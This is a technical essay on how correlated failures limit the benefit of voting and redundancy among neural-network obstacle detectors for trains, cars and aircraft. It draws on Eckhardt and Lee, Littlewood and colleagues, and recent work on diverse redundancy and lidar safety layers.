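Engineers usually know how often each of two runway detectors is wrong, but seldom how often both are wrong at the same time. In the 1980s, researchers studying conventional software worked out how these rates are related when failures are not independent, and their formulas apply almost unchanged to neural networks.

### The vote when errors are independent

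Suppose three networks process each image from the freight train's camera, and the voter reports an obstacle if at least two of them do. Each network misses a person with probability p, independently of the others. The voter misses the person if two or more networks do. Exactly two miss with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs, and all three miss with probability p³. The voter's probability of missing the person is therefore 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

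Gleirscher and colleagues took a misclassification probability of 0.02 from the literature. At that value, the vote would fail with probability 0.0012, about a seventeenth as often as one network. At p = 0.001, it would fail less than 1/300 as often. But when p is above one half, the vote is wrong more often than a single network. Three networks that are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time.

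The formula assumes a perfect voter. It also counts every case in which two networks are wrong as a failure, even if their outputs differ and the voter could detect the disagreement. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, made the same choice because they were considering systems such as flight control, which may have no safe state to fall back on. A freight train can stop, so its designers could have it brake whenever any one network reports an obstacle. The train would then miss an obstacle only if all three networks failed, with probability p³, but it would also stop for any network's false alarm.

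### Why independence would solve the testing problem

Engineers want independence so much because demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing alone takes too long. If each hour of operation is one trial that fails with probability λ, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−λn). Engineers can claim a rate below λ with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which happens when λn reaches about 3. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test needs about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which would take a thousand trains running day and night more than three centuries.

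Now suppose the train has two channels, and detection by either is enough. If they fail independently, each can be allowed to fail about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, because the product of the two rates is 10⁻⁹. Each channel then needs only about 95,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred trains could complete in 40 days. However, showing each rate with 95% confidence gives only 90% confidence in their product, since either might be wrong. Restoring the 95% raises the requirement to about 117,000 hours per channel, which is still practical.

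Engineers have completed tests on this scale. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ requires about 46,000 demands (occasions on which a safety system must act) without a failure. They report such a test for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

Almost all the saving comes from assuming that the channels fail independently. If both channels run side by side for 95,000 hours and neither fails, the test shows only that joint failures occur less than about once in 32,000 hours. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates lowers that bound by another factor of about 32,000, with no further evidence.

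People who propose voting among AI models sometimes assume in passing that the models' errors are independent. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends ensembles of networks with different architectures, training data or random starting weights, on the grounds that such models "make independent errors". This is an empirical claim, and there is a simple reason to doubt it.

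### Why separate development does not produce independent failures

Some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee, working at NASA, represented an input's difficulty with a function θ(x), the proportion of all possible programs for a given specification that would fail on input x. For the train, the programs are all the networks that a certain training method might produce with different teams, samples of images and random starting weights, and θ(x) is the fraction that would miss the person in image x. It is close to zero for an adult standing in daylight, and may be close to one for someone in grey clothes crouching between the rails.

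In this model, independent development means drawing two networks at random from that population, so that neither draw affects the other. On any particular image x, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the probability for an unknown image, average this over all the images the train will meet:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average error rate of a single network, and its square is the probability that two networks both fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from image to image. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every image is equally hard. Under this model, separately developed networks will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

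Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins in conditions that vary. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other, and both conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. Because the coins share the conditions, seeing one land tails is evidence about which condition applies, even though neither coin influences the other. In the same way, a miss by one network is evidence that the image is hard, which makes a miss by the other more likely.

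A discrepancy of one percentage point is small, but assuming independence causes much larger relative errors at the low failure rates that safety requires. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program fails on about one input in 5,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would fail more than 100,000 times less often than a single program. In the model, the vote fails only about 100 times less often, and seventeen programs are needed to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Eckhardt and Lee chose the distribution of difficulty by judgement because they had no data to estimate it.

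Physical components can show the same effect. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies similar mathematics to redundant parts whose chance of failing varies with the operating environment. Two boards in the same hot cabinet would be an example.

### A worked example with hard and easy images

For a three-way vote, the failure probability on image x is 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³, again averaged over images. Suppose that every image shows a person on the track. In 1% of the images the person is hard to recognise, with θ = 0.9, and in the rest θ = 0.001. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Out of 100,000 images, the expected misses are:

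| Images | Number | Missed by one network | Missed by the three-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 900 | 972 |
| Other | 99,000 | 99 | 0.3 |
| All | 100,000 | 999 | 972 |

One network fails on about 1.0% of the images, and the vote fails on about 0.97%. Putting the 1.0% into the independence formula gives 0.03% for the vote, so an engineer who relied on the formula would understate the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

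*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a useful measure for this called redundancy effectiveness, which is the improvement voting actually achieves as a share of the improvement predicted if failures were independent. The measure was designed for programs written by AI, but in this example it would be about 3%.

The vote removes nearly all the errors on ordinary images, but those were only a tenth of the total. On hard images it makes failure more likely. Replacing one network with a three-way vote changes the failure probability by θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1), which is positive when θ is between one half and one. If nine networks in ten miss the crouching person, a single network has a 10% chance of detecting him, but a three-way vote has only a 2.8% chance, because at least two of the three networks must detect him.

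Adding more networks raises the failure rate here. It is 0.99% with five networks and approaches 1% as their number grows, because with enough networks the majority is wrong on nearly every hard image. Eckhardt and Lee found similar cases in which the failure rate was lowest at an intermediate number of versions.

Better performance on ordinary images can make the vote worse than a single network. If the error rate on those images falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, one network fails on 0.91% of all images, while the vote fails on 0.97%. Voting then removes too few errors on ordinary images to offset the errors it adds on hard ones.

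The average error rate alone therefore can't show whether voting is worthwhile. In every row of the following table, a single network is wrong on about 1% of images.

| Share of images that are hard | θ on hard images | θ on the rest | Failure rate of the three-way vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.01 | 0.03% |
| 9% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.25% |
| 2.25% | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.79% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.97% |

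Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting helps on average if θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, never exceeds one half. They thought it "perhaps highly unlikely" that 60% of conventional programs would fail on the same input. That assumption seems less safe for neural networks, because most of them could fail at once on a posture missing from all their training images.

Dependence between versions reduces the benefit of voting without necessarily removing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program written by AI and found that their failures were not independent, but majority votes among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A reduction by about a factor of three is useful, but rail and aviation targets are several orders of magnitude below the error rate of a single network.

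### Networks chosen to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different development method with its own difficulty function. This is known as forced diversity. The train might combine a camera network with a laser scanner, for example. If θ_A and θ_B are their difficulty functions, then

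P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when images that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, and the two channels then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the camera has trouble in 1% of situations, mostly at night, and the laser scanner in a different 1%, mostly in heavy spray. As before, θ is 0.9 in a channel's hard situations and 0.001 elsewhere. Each channel fails about 1% of the time, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.01%. The actual rate is 0.002%, about a fifth of that.

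A small overlap between the two channels' hard situations reverses this result. If a tenth of each channel's hard situations are hard for both, the joint failure rate rises to 0.083%, about eight times what it would be if the channels failed independently. In this example, the pair does worse than independent channels would once the overlap exceeds about one hard situation in a hundred, and spray at night could easily cause that much overlap.

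Littlewood and colleagues think there is currently no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. The covariance was positive in data from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with separately written programs. It was negative in another experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

A weaker result, which is easier to use, applies when two methods are equally reliable and only one channel needs to succeed. A pair of channels that combines the methods can then be expected to do at least as well as a pair built with only one of them. Littlewood and Miller also found the best way to divide several methods among such channels. With five channels and three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

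Majority votes have no such simple rule. Suppose 1% of images show people at night, another 1% show people in snow and another 1% show people against low sun. Network A misses everyone at night and in snow, B misses everyone in snow and against the sun, and C misses everyone at night and against the sun. Each network alone fails on 2% of images. But two of the three are wrong on every difficult image, so the vote fails on 3%, whereas three identical copies of A would fail on only 2%. A train that braked whenever any one network reported a person would miss nobody. Diversity helps most under a rule that lets one correct network decide the outcome, but such a rule also causes more false alarms.

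Improving the networks can also make them less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. Similarly, if two teams retrained their networks on the same reported misses, each network would improve, but the remaining errors might be the ones they share.

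### Errors that last from frame to frame

A camera takes many pictures of the same person, so a system can take a vote among a single network's results from different frames. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) found that a majority vote over 50 frames made detection more accurate and steadier. According to the paper, this is because errors from causes such as motion blur often affect only isolated frames. The correct frames around a missed detection can then outvote it.

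Other errors last as long as their cause. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) followed a group of people walking towards a dark part of a scene. As the light on them faded, the system increasingly undercounted them over a run of frames.

Suppose the train's network examines ten images a second and misses a person for 30 frames in a row, with correct detections before and after. A majority vote over the latest five frames becomes wrong at the third missed frame and stays wrong for two frames after the last. The vote therefore also misses the person for 30 frames, starting two frames later. Outvoting the run would take a window of at least 61 frames, or about six seconds, in which a train at 120 km/h covers roughly 200 metres. If the run starts when the person first comes into view, there are no earlier detections to help.

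Combining several networks doesn't solve this by itself. If a dark patch makes θ high for all of them, the majority can be wrong for as long as the person stays there.

The length of such gaps can matter more than how common they are. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examined an automated car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. A network that misses a single run of 30 frames in an hour may therefore be more dangerous than one that misses every tenth frame.

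An error rate per frame must therefore be converted before it can be used in a safety argument. *The missing link* (2021), which describes a safety case for perception in automated driving, uses a "linking expression" to bound the probability of a hazardous sequence from the probabilities of errors in single frames. The expression may have to change with conditions, since rain, for instance, can cause a series of errors.

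Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that successive inputs are independent, but video frames are not. Littlewood and colleagues expect failures on successive inputs to be positively correlated, and know of no simple way to estimate how strongly. They recommend treating a long period, such as a whole mission, as one trial. For the train, a trial could be one complete encounter with an obstacle, from when the obstacle becomes visible until braking would no longer help. Counting encounters is more accurate than counting frames, but much slower. At ten images a second, 95,000 frames take less than three hours to record. Showing with 95% confidence that the train misses fewer than one obstacle in a thousand takes about 3,000 encounters, or about four years for one train that meets two obstacles a day.

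### Pairing a network with a channel that may be perfect

Nobody knows the value of the covariance, but Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to do without it when one channel is very simple. Their example was again Sizewell B, which has a protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut down the reactor. Nobody could plausibly claim that the software had no faults, but the hard-wired system might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never suffer a critical failure however long it runs.

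Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect depends on its whole design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, but the failure is not evidence about whether B contains a fault. The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B, with no covariance term.

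Assessors have to estimate p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby represent such shared doubts with a separate probability C that a common cause defeats the whole system. The probability that the system fails on a demand is then at most C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. With values they consider plausible, 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

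Improving the channels further would achieve little. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, gives another way to handle related doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident in the claim about A and 90% confident in the claim about B can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two claims, however the doubts are related.

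Littlewood and Rushby point out that the argument could provide a formal basis for the aviation rule that allows a level C channel to operate beside a level A monitor. They also admit that no one has experience assessing the probability that a channel is imperfect. Their values for p_B are based on judgements about how well engineers can verify simple designs.

For perception, a more serious objection is that a perfect program can still depend on an imperfect measurement. Suppose channel B makes the train brake whenever a laser scanner finds enough points above the rails. The program is short, and engineers might prove that it is correct. But a person in dark, wet clothes may reflect too little light for the scanner to find enough points, and then the train won't brake even though the program has no errors.

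Littlewood and Rushby recognise this limit. How well a monitored property matches the real event varies from one demand to another, so they treat this match as a matter of reliability, not perfection. Their example is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as evidence of a faulty data bus. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, and the resulting reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

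The product p_A × p_B can therefore cover design faults in the laser channel's program, but not people the laser fails to detect. For those failures, the engineer still needs Littlewood and Miller's covariance. A simple channel is still attractive, because engineers can probably list and test a laser's failure conditions more completely than a neural network's.

A second channel that can stop the vehicle also adds false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor must either have a very small probability of raising them or be used for a task where they do little harm.

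### What engineers would have to measure

These formulas don't give the value of θ for a real network. Estimating it directly means running many separately developed versions on the same input, which Littlewood and colleagues considered unrealistic for a new software project. It is easier with neural networks, because one team can train the same design a hundred times from different random weights and count how many of the trained networks miss each person. But this measures difficulty only for that training method and the team's images.

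The train will also carry specific networks, not random draws from a population, so its combination may do better or worse than the average. Once the weights are fixed, each network is either right or wrong on each image, and the system's failure rate depends on how often enough of them are wrong at once to make the vote wrong. Engineers therefore have to test the chosen networks on the same images and count how often they fail together.

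Sorting the images by conditions can reveal part of the problem with less effort. Suppose two networks each miss 10% of people at night and 0.1% by day, and a tenth of the encounters happen at night. Each network then misses about 1.1% of people overall, and multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both miss the same person 0.012% of the time. Multiplying the night rates and the day rates separately, then averaging the results by how often each condition occurs, gives 0.1%, about eight times as much. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators use the higher figure to limit what a manufacturer may claim. Even that figure is probably optimistic, because some night images are harder than others.

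When the target failure rate is very low, checking that two channels fail independently takes as long as the direct test that independence was supposed to avoid. Suppose channels A and B each fail 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour and the target for the pair is 10⁻⁹. Then B may share no more than about one in 32,000 of A's failures. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 failures of A, none of them shared by B. Since A fails only once in about 32,000 hours, collecting that many failures would take 3 × 10⁹ hours. Engineers can find failures faster by searching for hard images or staging them, but then they have to establish how often each kind occurs on the line.

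## Designs for comparing and checking network outputs

Engineers have to decide when two outputs agree before they can count how often two networks fail together, or let three networks vote aboard a moving train. This is easy for replicated computers running the same program, because their outputs should be identical and any differing bit means a fault. With two different detectors, a bit-for-bit comparison would signal a fault in nearly every image, even when both had found the same person. For example, one may draw its box around the person from column 250 of the image to column 270, and the other from column 252 to column 273.

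Caro, Brando and Abella (2024), in *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, conclude that engineers must judge network outputs by their meaning, for example by whether the confidence in a detection is above a threshold. This approach, called semantic comparison, allows voting between different networks, but the voter needs several settings, each of which can be wrong.

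### Matching two detectors' results

Before comparing results, the voter must match them by when the camera took the picture, not by when they arrive, because networks take different amounts of time to process an image. It also needs a rule for when a network has not produced a result in time. Treating a missing result as "no obstacle" could cause the system to miss a person, so it is safer to treat it as a fault or as a vote to brake.

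Next, the voter pairs boxes from the two detectors, usually by their intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For each box from one detector, the voter finds the best-scoring box from the other and treats the two as the same object if their score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

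A fixed overlap threshold makes small objects harder to match. Two boxes measuring 20 by 60 pixels and offset horizontally by two pixels have an overlap score of 0.82. For a more distant person, with boxes of 5 by 15 pixels, the same offset gives a score of 0.43. The voter would treat these smaller boxes as two objects with one vote each, and a majority rule would discard both, although both detectors had found the person.

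Comparing boxes from images taken at different times also lowers their overlap score. At ten images a second, a person half a metre wide who crosses the track at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between images. The person's boxes then have an overlap score of 0.54 in successive images and only 0.25 in images two apart. A fast train has to detect people while they are still small in the image, so its voter probably needs a looser threshold for small boxes, or should compare positions in metres.

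Labels are another source of false disagreement. If one detector labels a crouching man "person" and another labels him "animal", the train should brake either way. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), a tool based on Caro, Brando and Abella's design, merges cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into one "vehicle" class. In *Synergistic Redundancy* (2022), Bansal, Yu and colleagues go further and argue that avoiding a collision requires knowing that an obstacle exists but not what it is, and that a network that detects and classifies obstacles together can miss one because its confidence in the class is low.

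For braking, the voter only has to determine whether something is in the train's path and how far away it is. The detectors' distance estimates will differ a little, and the cautious choice is to output the shortest.

An object that appears in only one detector's output may be a false alarm, a real person the other detectors missed, or a real person whose boxes failed to match, and one image isn't enough to tell which. The designers can have the train slow down while the voter checks another sensor or waits to see whether the object reappears. Waiting for three more images takes 0.3 seconds, during which a train at 120 km/h travels 10 metres.

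### A vote among three detectors

In the following example, three detectors process the same picture, which shows a person standing on the track and, further along, the shadow of a mast across the rails. Each detector discards any detection with a confidence below 0.5.

| Detector | Person | Shadow, labelled "person" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Columns 250–270, rows 200–260, confidence 0.83 | Discarded (0.12) |
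| B | Columns 252–273, rows 203–262, confidence 0.71 | Discarded (0.20) |
| C | Discarded (0.41) | Reported (0.55) |

The boxes from A and B have areas of 1,200 and 1,239 pixels and overlap by 1,026, so together they cover 1,413. Their score is 1,026/1,413, or 0.73, and the voter counts them as one object with two votes, while the shadow has one vote.

Suppose two of three detectors report a person on the track, and one reports a shadow as an obstacle. If all three must agree, the voter reports nothing and the train hits the person. A majority vote correctly reports the person and drops the shadow. If any one detector can trigger the brakes, the train stops for the person, but it would also stop for the shadow if the track were empty.

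Detector C responded to the person, but too weakly to pass its threshold. A voter that received the raw confidences could average them to get 0.65, which is enough to report the person. But if the three confidences had been 0.62, 0.41 and 0.38, the average would have been 0.47. Averaging and majority voting would both have missed the person, and only a rule that takes the highest confidence would have reported them.

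### What each rule costs

Suppose each detector misses 2% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of images of a clear track. If their errors were independent, the three rules would perform as follows.

| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2% | 1% |
| All three must agree | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.12% | 0.03% |
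| Any one is enough | 0.0008% | 3% |

Where the table shows an improvement over a single detector, the real figures are worse because detectors share some errors, but the direction of the trade-off is the same. Under the "any one" rule, a 3% false alarm rate at ten images a second would mean a needless braking command about every three seconds, so the train could hardly run. The designers would have to require a detection to persist over several images, which reduces brief false alarms but delays the response to real people.

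"Unanimity" can also mean opposite things. Braking only when all detectors report an obstacle is the most dangerous rule in the table, whereas proceeding only when all of them report a clear track lets any one detector trigger braking.

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* measured a similar trade-off on images of handwritten digits. One network misread 0.42% of the test images, and another, of a different design, misread 1.51%. When both had to agree, 0.17% of the images produced a wrong digit and another 1.52% were left "undecided". Compared with using the better network alone, requiring agreement removed about five correct answers for every wrong one.

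The experimenters also added the scores of two similar networks and chose the digit with the highest total. This gave the right digit for 99.63% of images, slightly more than either network alone, and was never undecided, but the remaining errors came without warning. Allowing "undecided" results is worthwhile only if the vehicle can respond to them safely.

The "any one" rule suits a train, which can usually stop, provided that the voter filters out brief detections and the train can slow down before braking fully. Stopping may be worse than going on in some cases, such as a fire on board in a tunnel.

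Braking hard on a motorway is risky because the vehicle behind may run into the car. One solution is a graded response, in which one detector can slow the car gently but two must agree before it brakes hard. Researchers have also tried weighting votes on traffic signs by how much harm each kind of mistake could do.

An aircraft on final approach needs to know its position, so a detector that reports only whether there is an obstacle is of little use. If three detectors place the runway's centre line 0.5, 0.8 and 40 metres to the left, the one bad value pulls their average to about 14 metres, which would misdirect the steering. The middle value, 0.8 metres, stays reasonable as long as only one detector is badly wrong. The best rule for handling disagreement can change during a landing. High above the ground, designers can let any disagreement end the approach, because the aircraft can climb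 away and try again. In the last seconds before touchdown, climbing is riskier, particularly if the system cannot tell where the runway is, so it may be better to continue using the middle value.

### Diverse networks, or one network and altered pictures

In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) propose using redundancy and diversity to reconcile neural networks with the safety standards. They attribute the conflict to the networks' statistical nature and dependence on training data. The article illustrates the idea with examples, so it is better evidence for the design principle than for any particular failure rate.

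Some of the same researchers continued this work in 2024 with *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues), which took inspiration from cascades. In a cascade, each new network receives the input together with the results of the earlier ones, and the last stage may be able to reject the input instead of answering. A later network could learn to correct an earlier one but could also learn to rely on it, so a safety assessor would have good reason to treat a cascade as one channel, however many networks it contains.

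Caro, Brando and Abella suggest running one network two or three times on altered copies of the same picture, which takes fewer resources than training several networks. The alterations should change the numbers inside the network but leave the correct answer the same. Options in the Barcelona tool include mirroring the image, shifting it by five pixels, rotating it by 0.8 degrees, blurring it and adding a little noise. The tool reverses any mirroring or shift after each run so that the boxes line up, then merges the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum.

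Caro, Brando and Abella claim that this protects against both random hardware faults and inaccuracies in the model. They tested it with YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, on people and vehicles in everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and on vehicles only in road scenes from the KITTI dataset. To imitate a hardware fault, the tool picks a random layer of the network and corrupts one of its operations. It can corrupt that operation in one run or in all of them, as a lasting defect in a shared circuit might.

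There is good reason to think this design protects against hardware faults. A single flipped bit would usually spoil only one run, and even a fault that hit the same operation in every run would affect different numbers each time, so the resulting errors might differ. However, the published version runs all copies on one graphics processor, so a failure of the whole chip would stop them all.

The claim about model errors holds for a narrower class of mistakes. If the network's confidence in a person is 0.48, shifting the input slightly may well raise it above 0.5. But all the runs use the same weights, so if training did not prepare the network for a crouching man in grey clothes, it will probably miss him in every run.

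In the experiments on digits, one network misread 11 images of the figure 8. When the experimenters rotated these images in steps of one degree, the network recognised each of them at some angle, and 10 of the 11 at about 340 degrees. But the experimenters could look for a helpful angle because they knew which images the network had misread. The designers of a train's perception system would have to choose the alteration in advance, without knowing whether the network would misread a given image.

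Disagreement between a detector's outputs on altered copies of the same image can also serve as a warning sign. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) describes a method that changes an image's colours or brightness several times, runs the detector on each version, matches the resulting boxes by overlap and averages the best matches into one score. It needs no labelled images, so operators could use it on pictures from everyday service. A low score is a reason to examine the detector more closely, but a high score is weak evidence of safety because a detector can give the same wrong answer every time.

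### Keeping redundant networks in step

Pairing results by time stamp proved awkward on real hardware. In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues ran the same detection network on two similar Nvidia boards, processing each of 500 pictures 100 times per board. The two boards had different distributions of computing time and different outliers. The researchers suspected that the operating system's scheduling of the main processor caused the outliers, but they could not explain why the boards differed.

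A voter that compared results in order of arrival could therefore treat a slow result as a wrong one. Doran and colleagues think that a redundant pair of such boards is feasible, but only after substantial engineering to send both boards images at the same moment and remove the timing differences. They also point out that the main processor passes images to the graphics processor and results to the voter. A fault in the main processor could corrupt a correct result after the network had finished, so it must be dependable too.

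Doran and colleagues found it simpler to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. Two copies of the network and the voter could share one chip and one clock, and images might reach them without passing through the main processor. This would bring the pair close to hardware lockstep. The team was still building the circuit and had measured only a single network on the FPGA, not a synchronised pair. Even when finished, a version with identical networks would detect only hardware faults.

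### Who assures the voter

A faulty voter that always outputs "no obstacle" makes even three perfect detectors useless. The voter therefore needs the same assurance level as the whole function, and if the harm could be catastrophic, it must not be a single point of failure. Engineers can duplicate it or make the brakes apply whenever its "track clear" signal stops.

In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues propose separating the voter from the networks with a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated compartments. Each of the two compartments has its own operating system. Several diverse networks run under Linux in one compartment, which does not need certification. The voter runs in the other, which is certified, along with a monitor and a simpler controller that takes over in an emergency. A watchdog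 timer switches to this controller if the networks' results are late or missing, for example after a crash.

Biondi and colleagues conclude that the networks can be left out of certification entirely. That would be a great saving, but it depends on the monitor detecting when the networks are wrong. They describe designing the monitor as probably the hardest task and consider the question wide open. They suggest, among other options, a second, much smaller neural network that engineers could fully verify, since detecting a bad command may be easier than computing a good one.

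Cameras make this harder. In the proposed design, they connect only to the Linux compartment, because suitable driver software usually exists only there. All the networks therefore share one operating system and one source of images. If they all miss a person, the monitor can detect the error only by using the simpler sensors.

The voter is ordinary software with written requirements, so engineers can review it and test every branch. These checks can confirm, for example, that it matches boxes whose overlap score exceeds 0.5, but not that 0.5 is a good threshold, and it may well be a bad one for distant people. The designers have to test such settings on representative images, as they do the networks, so the voter is still subject to some of the statistical uncertainty it was supposed to avoid.

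### A simpler channel that checks the network

Bansal and colleagues give the checker its own way of finding obstacles. They divide the car's software into a mission layer, which does the driving and uses neural networks, and a safety layer, which contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. The safety layer uses no machine learning; it groups lidar measurements by geometry and marks anything that stands up from the road.

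If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the networks have not reported, it checks whether the car could hit the obstacle within the time it needs to stop. If so, it overrides the mission layer and brakes. Otherwise it only reports the obstacle to the mission layer, which can then process that part of the image again. The design is an attempt to build the kind of simple channel that Littlewood and Rushby had in mind in their argument about possible perfection.

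The main advantage is that the checker's limits can be written down. For the simulated lidar that Bansal and colleagues used, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y metres at a distance of x metres if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

It may detect smaller or more distant obstacles too, but without any guarantee. The guaranteed distance R for a given height is therefore (y + 0.034)/0.037, as long as this is within the lidar's range. A car travelling at speed v covers vL metres during the computing delay L and another v²/2a metres while braking at a deceleration a. It can stop in time if these two distances add up to no more than R − D, where D is a safety margin. The highest safe speed is therefore

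v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2a(R − D))

Bansal and colleagues set a to 7.5 m/s², L to 0.01 seconds and D to 0.1 metres, and took the height of the back of a car as 0.75 metres. These values give 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The other rows of the table use the same formula.

| Obstacle | Height | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 47 m | 95 km/h |
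| Back of a car | 0.75 m | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| Person lying on the road | 0.3 m | 9 m | 41 km/h |

No comparable formula exists for a camera network. The guarantee is also modest, since cars on a motorway drive faster than any speed in the table. Trains brake much more gently than cars, so with the same sensor, a train that slows at 0.7 m/s² would be guaranteed to stop for a standing adult only below about 29 km/h. A freight train at 120 km/h would need guaranteed detection almost 800 metres ahead.

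The guarantee also depends on three conditions. The obstacle must be wide enough that the laser beams don't pass on either side of it. It must not be too close, because the beams from the roof pass over low objects within about 7 metres, so the car needs extra sensors near the ground. And each beam must return from the first thing it meets. Fog, smoke and rain can violate this last condition, and presumably a dark, wet coat can too. Bansal and colleagues suggest reducing the maximum speed to about a third of its normal value in haze and a tenth in dense fog, which would lower a 64 km/h maximum to about 6 km/h in dense fog. They leave accurate measurement of the lidar's range in bad weather to later work.

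The researchers tested the design in a simulator, with Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo 5.0, as the mission layer. The car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 metres away. They ran each of the 80 combinations of speed and distance ten times in each of four configurations, and excluded runs in which the car went off the road. In one configuration, they injected faults that made the safety layer respond as though the mission layer had missed the vehicle. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that had braked as hard as possible from the start. At higher speeds, the car stopped in time in some runs but not in others.

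This is good evidence that the formula and the software fit together. But the missed detection was artificial, the only obstacle was one stationary vehicle, and both layers ran on the same computer, although the design calls for isolating them. The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds was also too short. The longest times that Bansal and colleagues measured for the safety layer's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the safe speed to about 17.4 m/s. This correction is small, but the measurements don't prove an upper bound on the delay.

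Every test run included an obstacle, so the tests also do not measure how often the checker would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic. Some of the successful stops at high speed occurred because a false detection had made the car brake early.

The safety layer is designed to catch only failures to detect an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the networks fail to detect the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once they detect it, the safety layer withdraws its override, even if the car then hits the deer, because it can't judge whether swerving or braking would cause a worse collision. The networks would therefore stay in control if they detected the deer but misjudged where it was going.

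### The SAFEXPLAIN demonstrators

The largest recent European attempt to turn such designs into reusable patterns was SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project on cars, trains and spacecraft that ran from October 2022 to September 2025. According to its progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the partners developed safety architectures for three degrees of reliance on machine learning. A network might only provide additional safety-related information, intervene in how the system manages safety, or perform the safety function itself.

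The partners also developed monitors for three kinds of doubtful result. One detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only on people. Another looks for unreliable predictions on familiar inputs. The third looks for images that contain too little information, for example because objects overlap. A voter could ignore a network or raise an alarm when a monitor flags its result. However, the monitors are also statistical, so their error rates need to be measured too.

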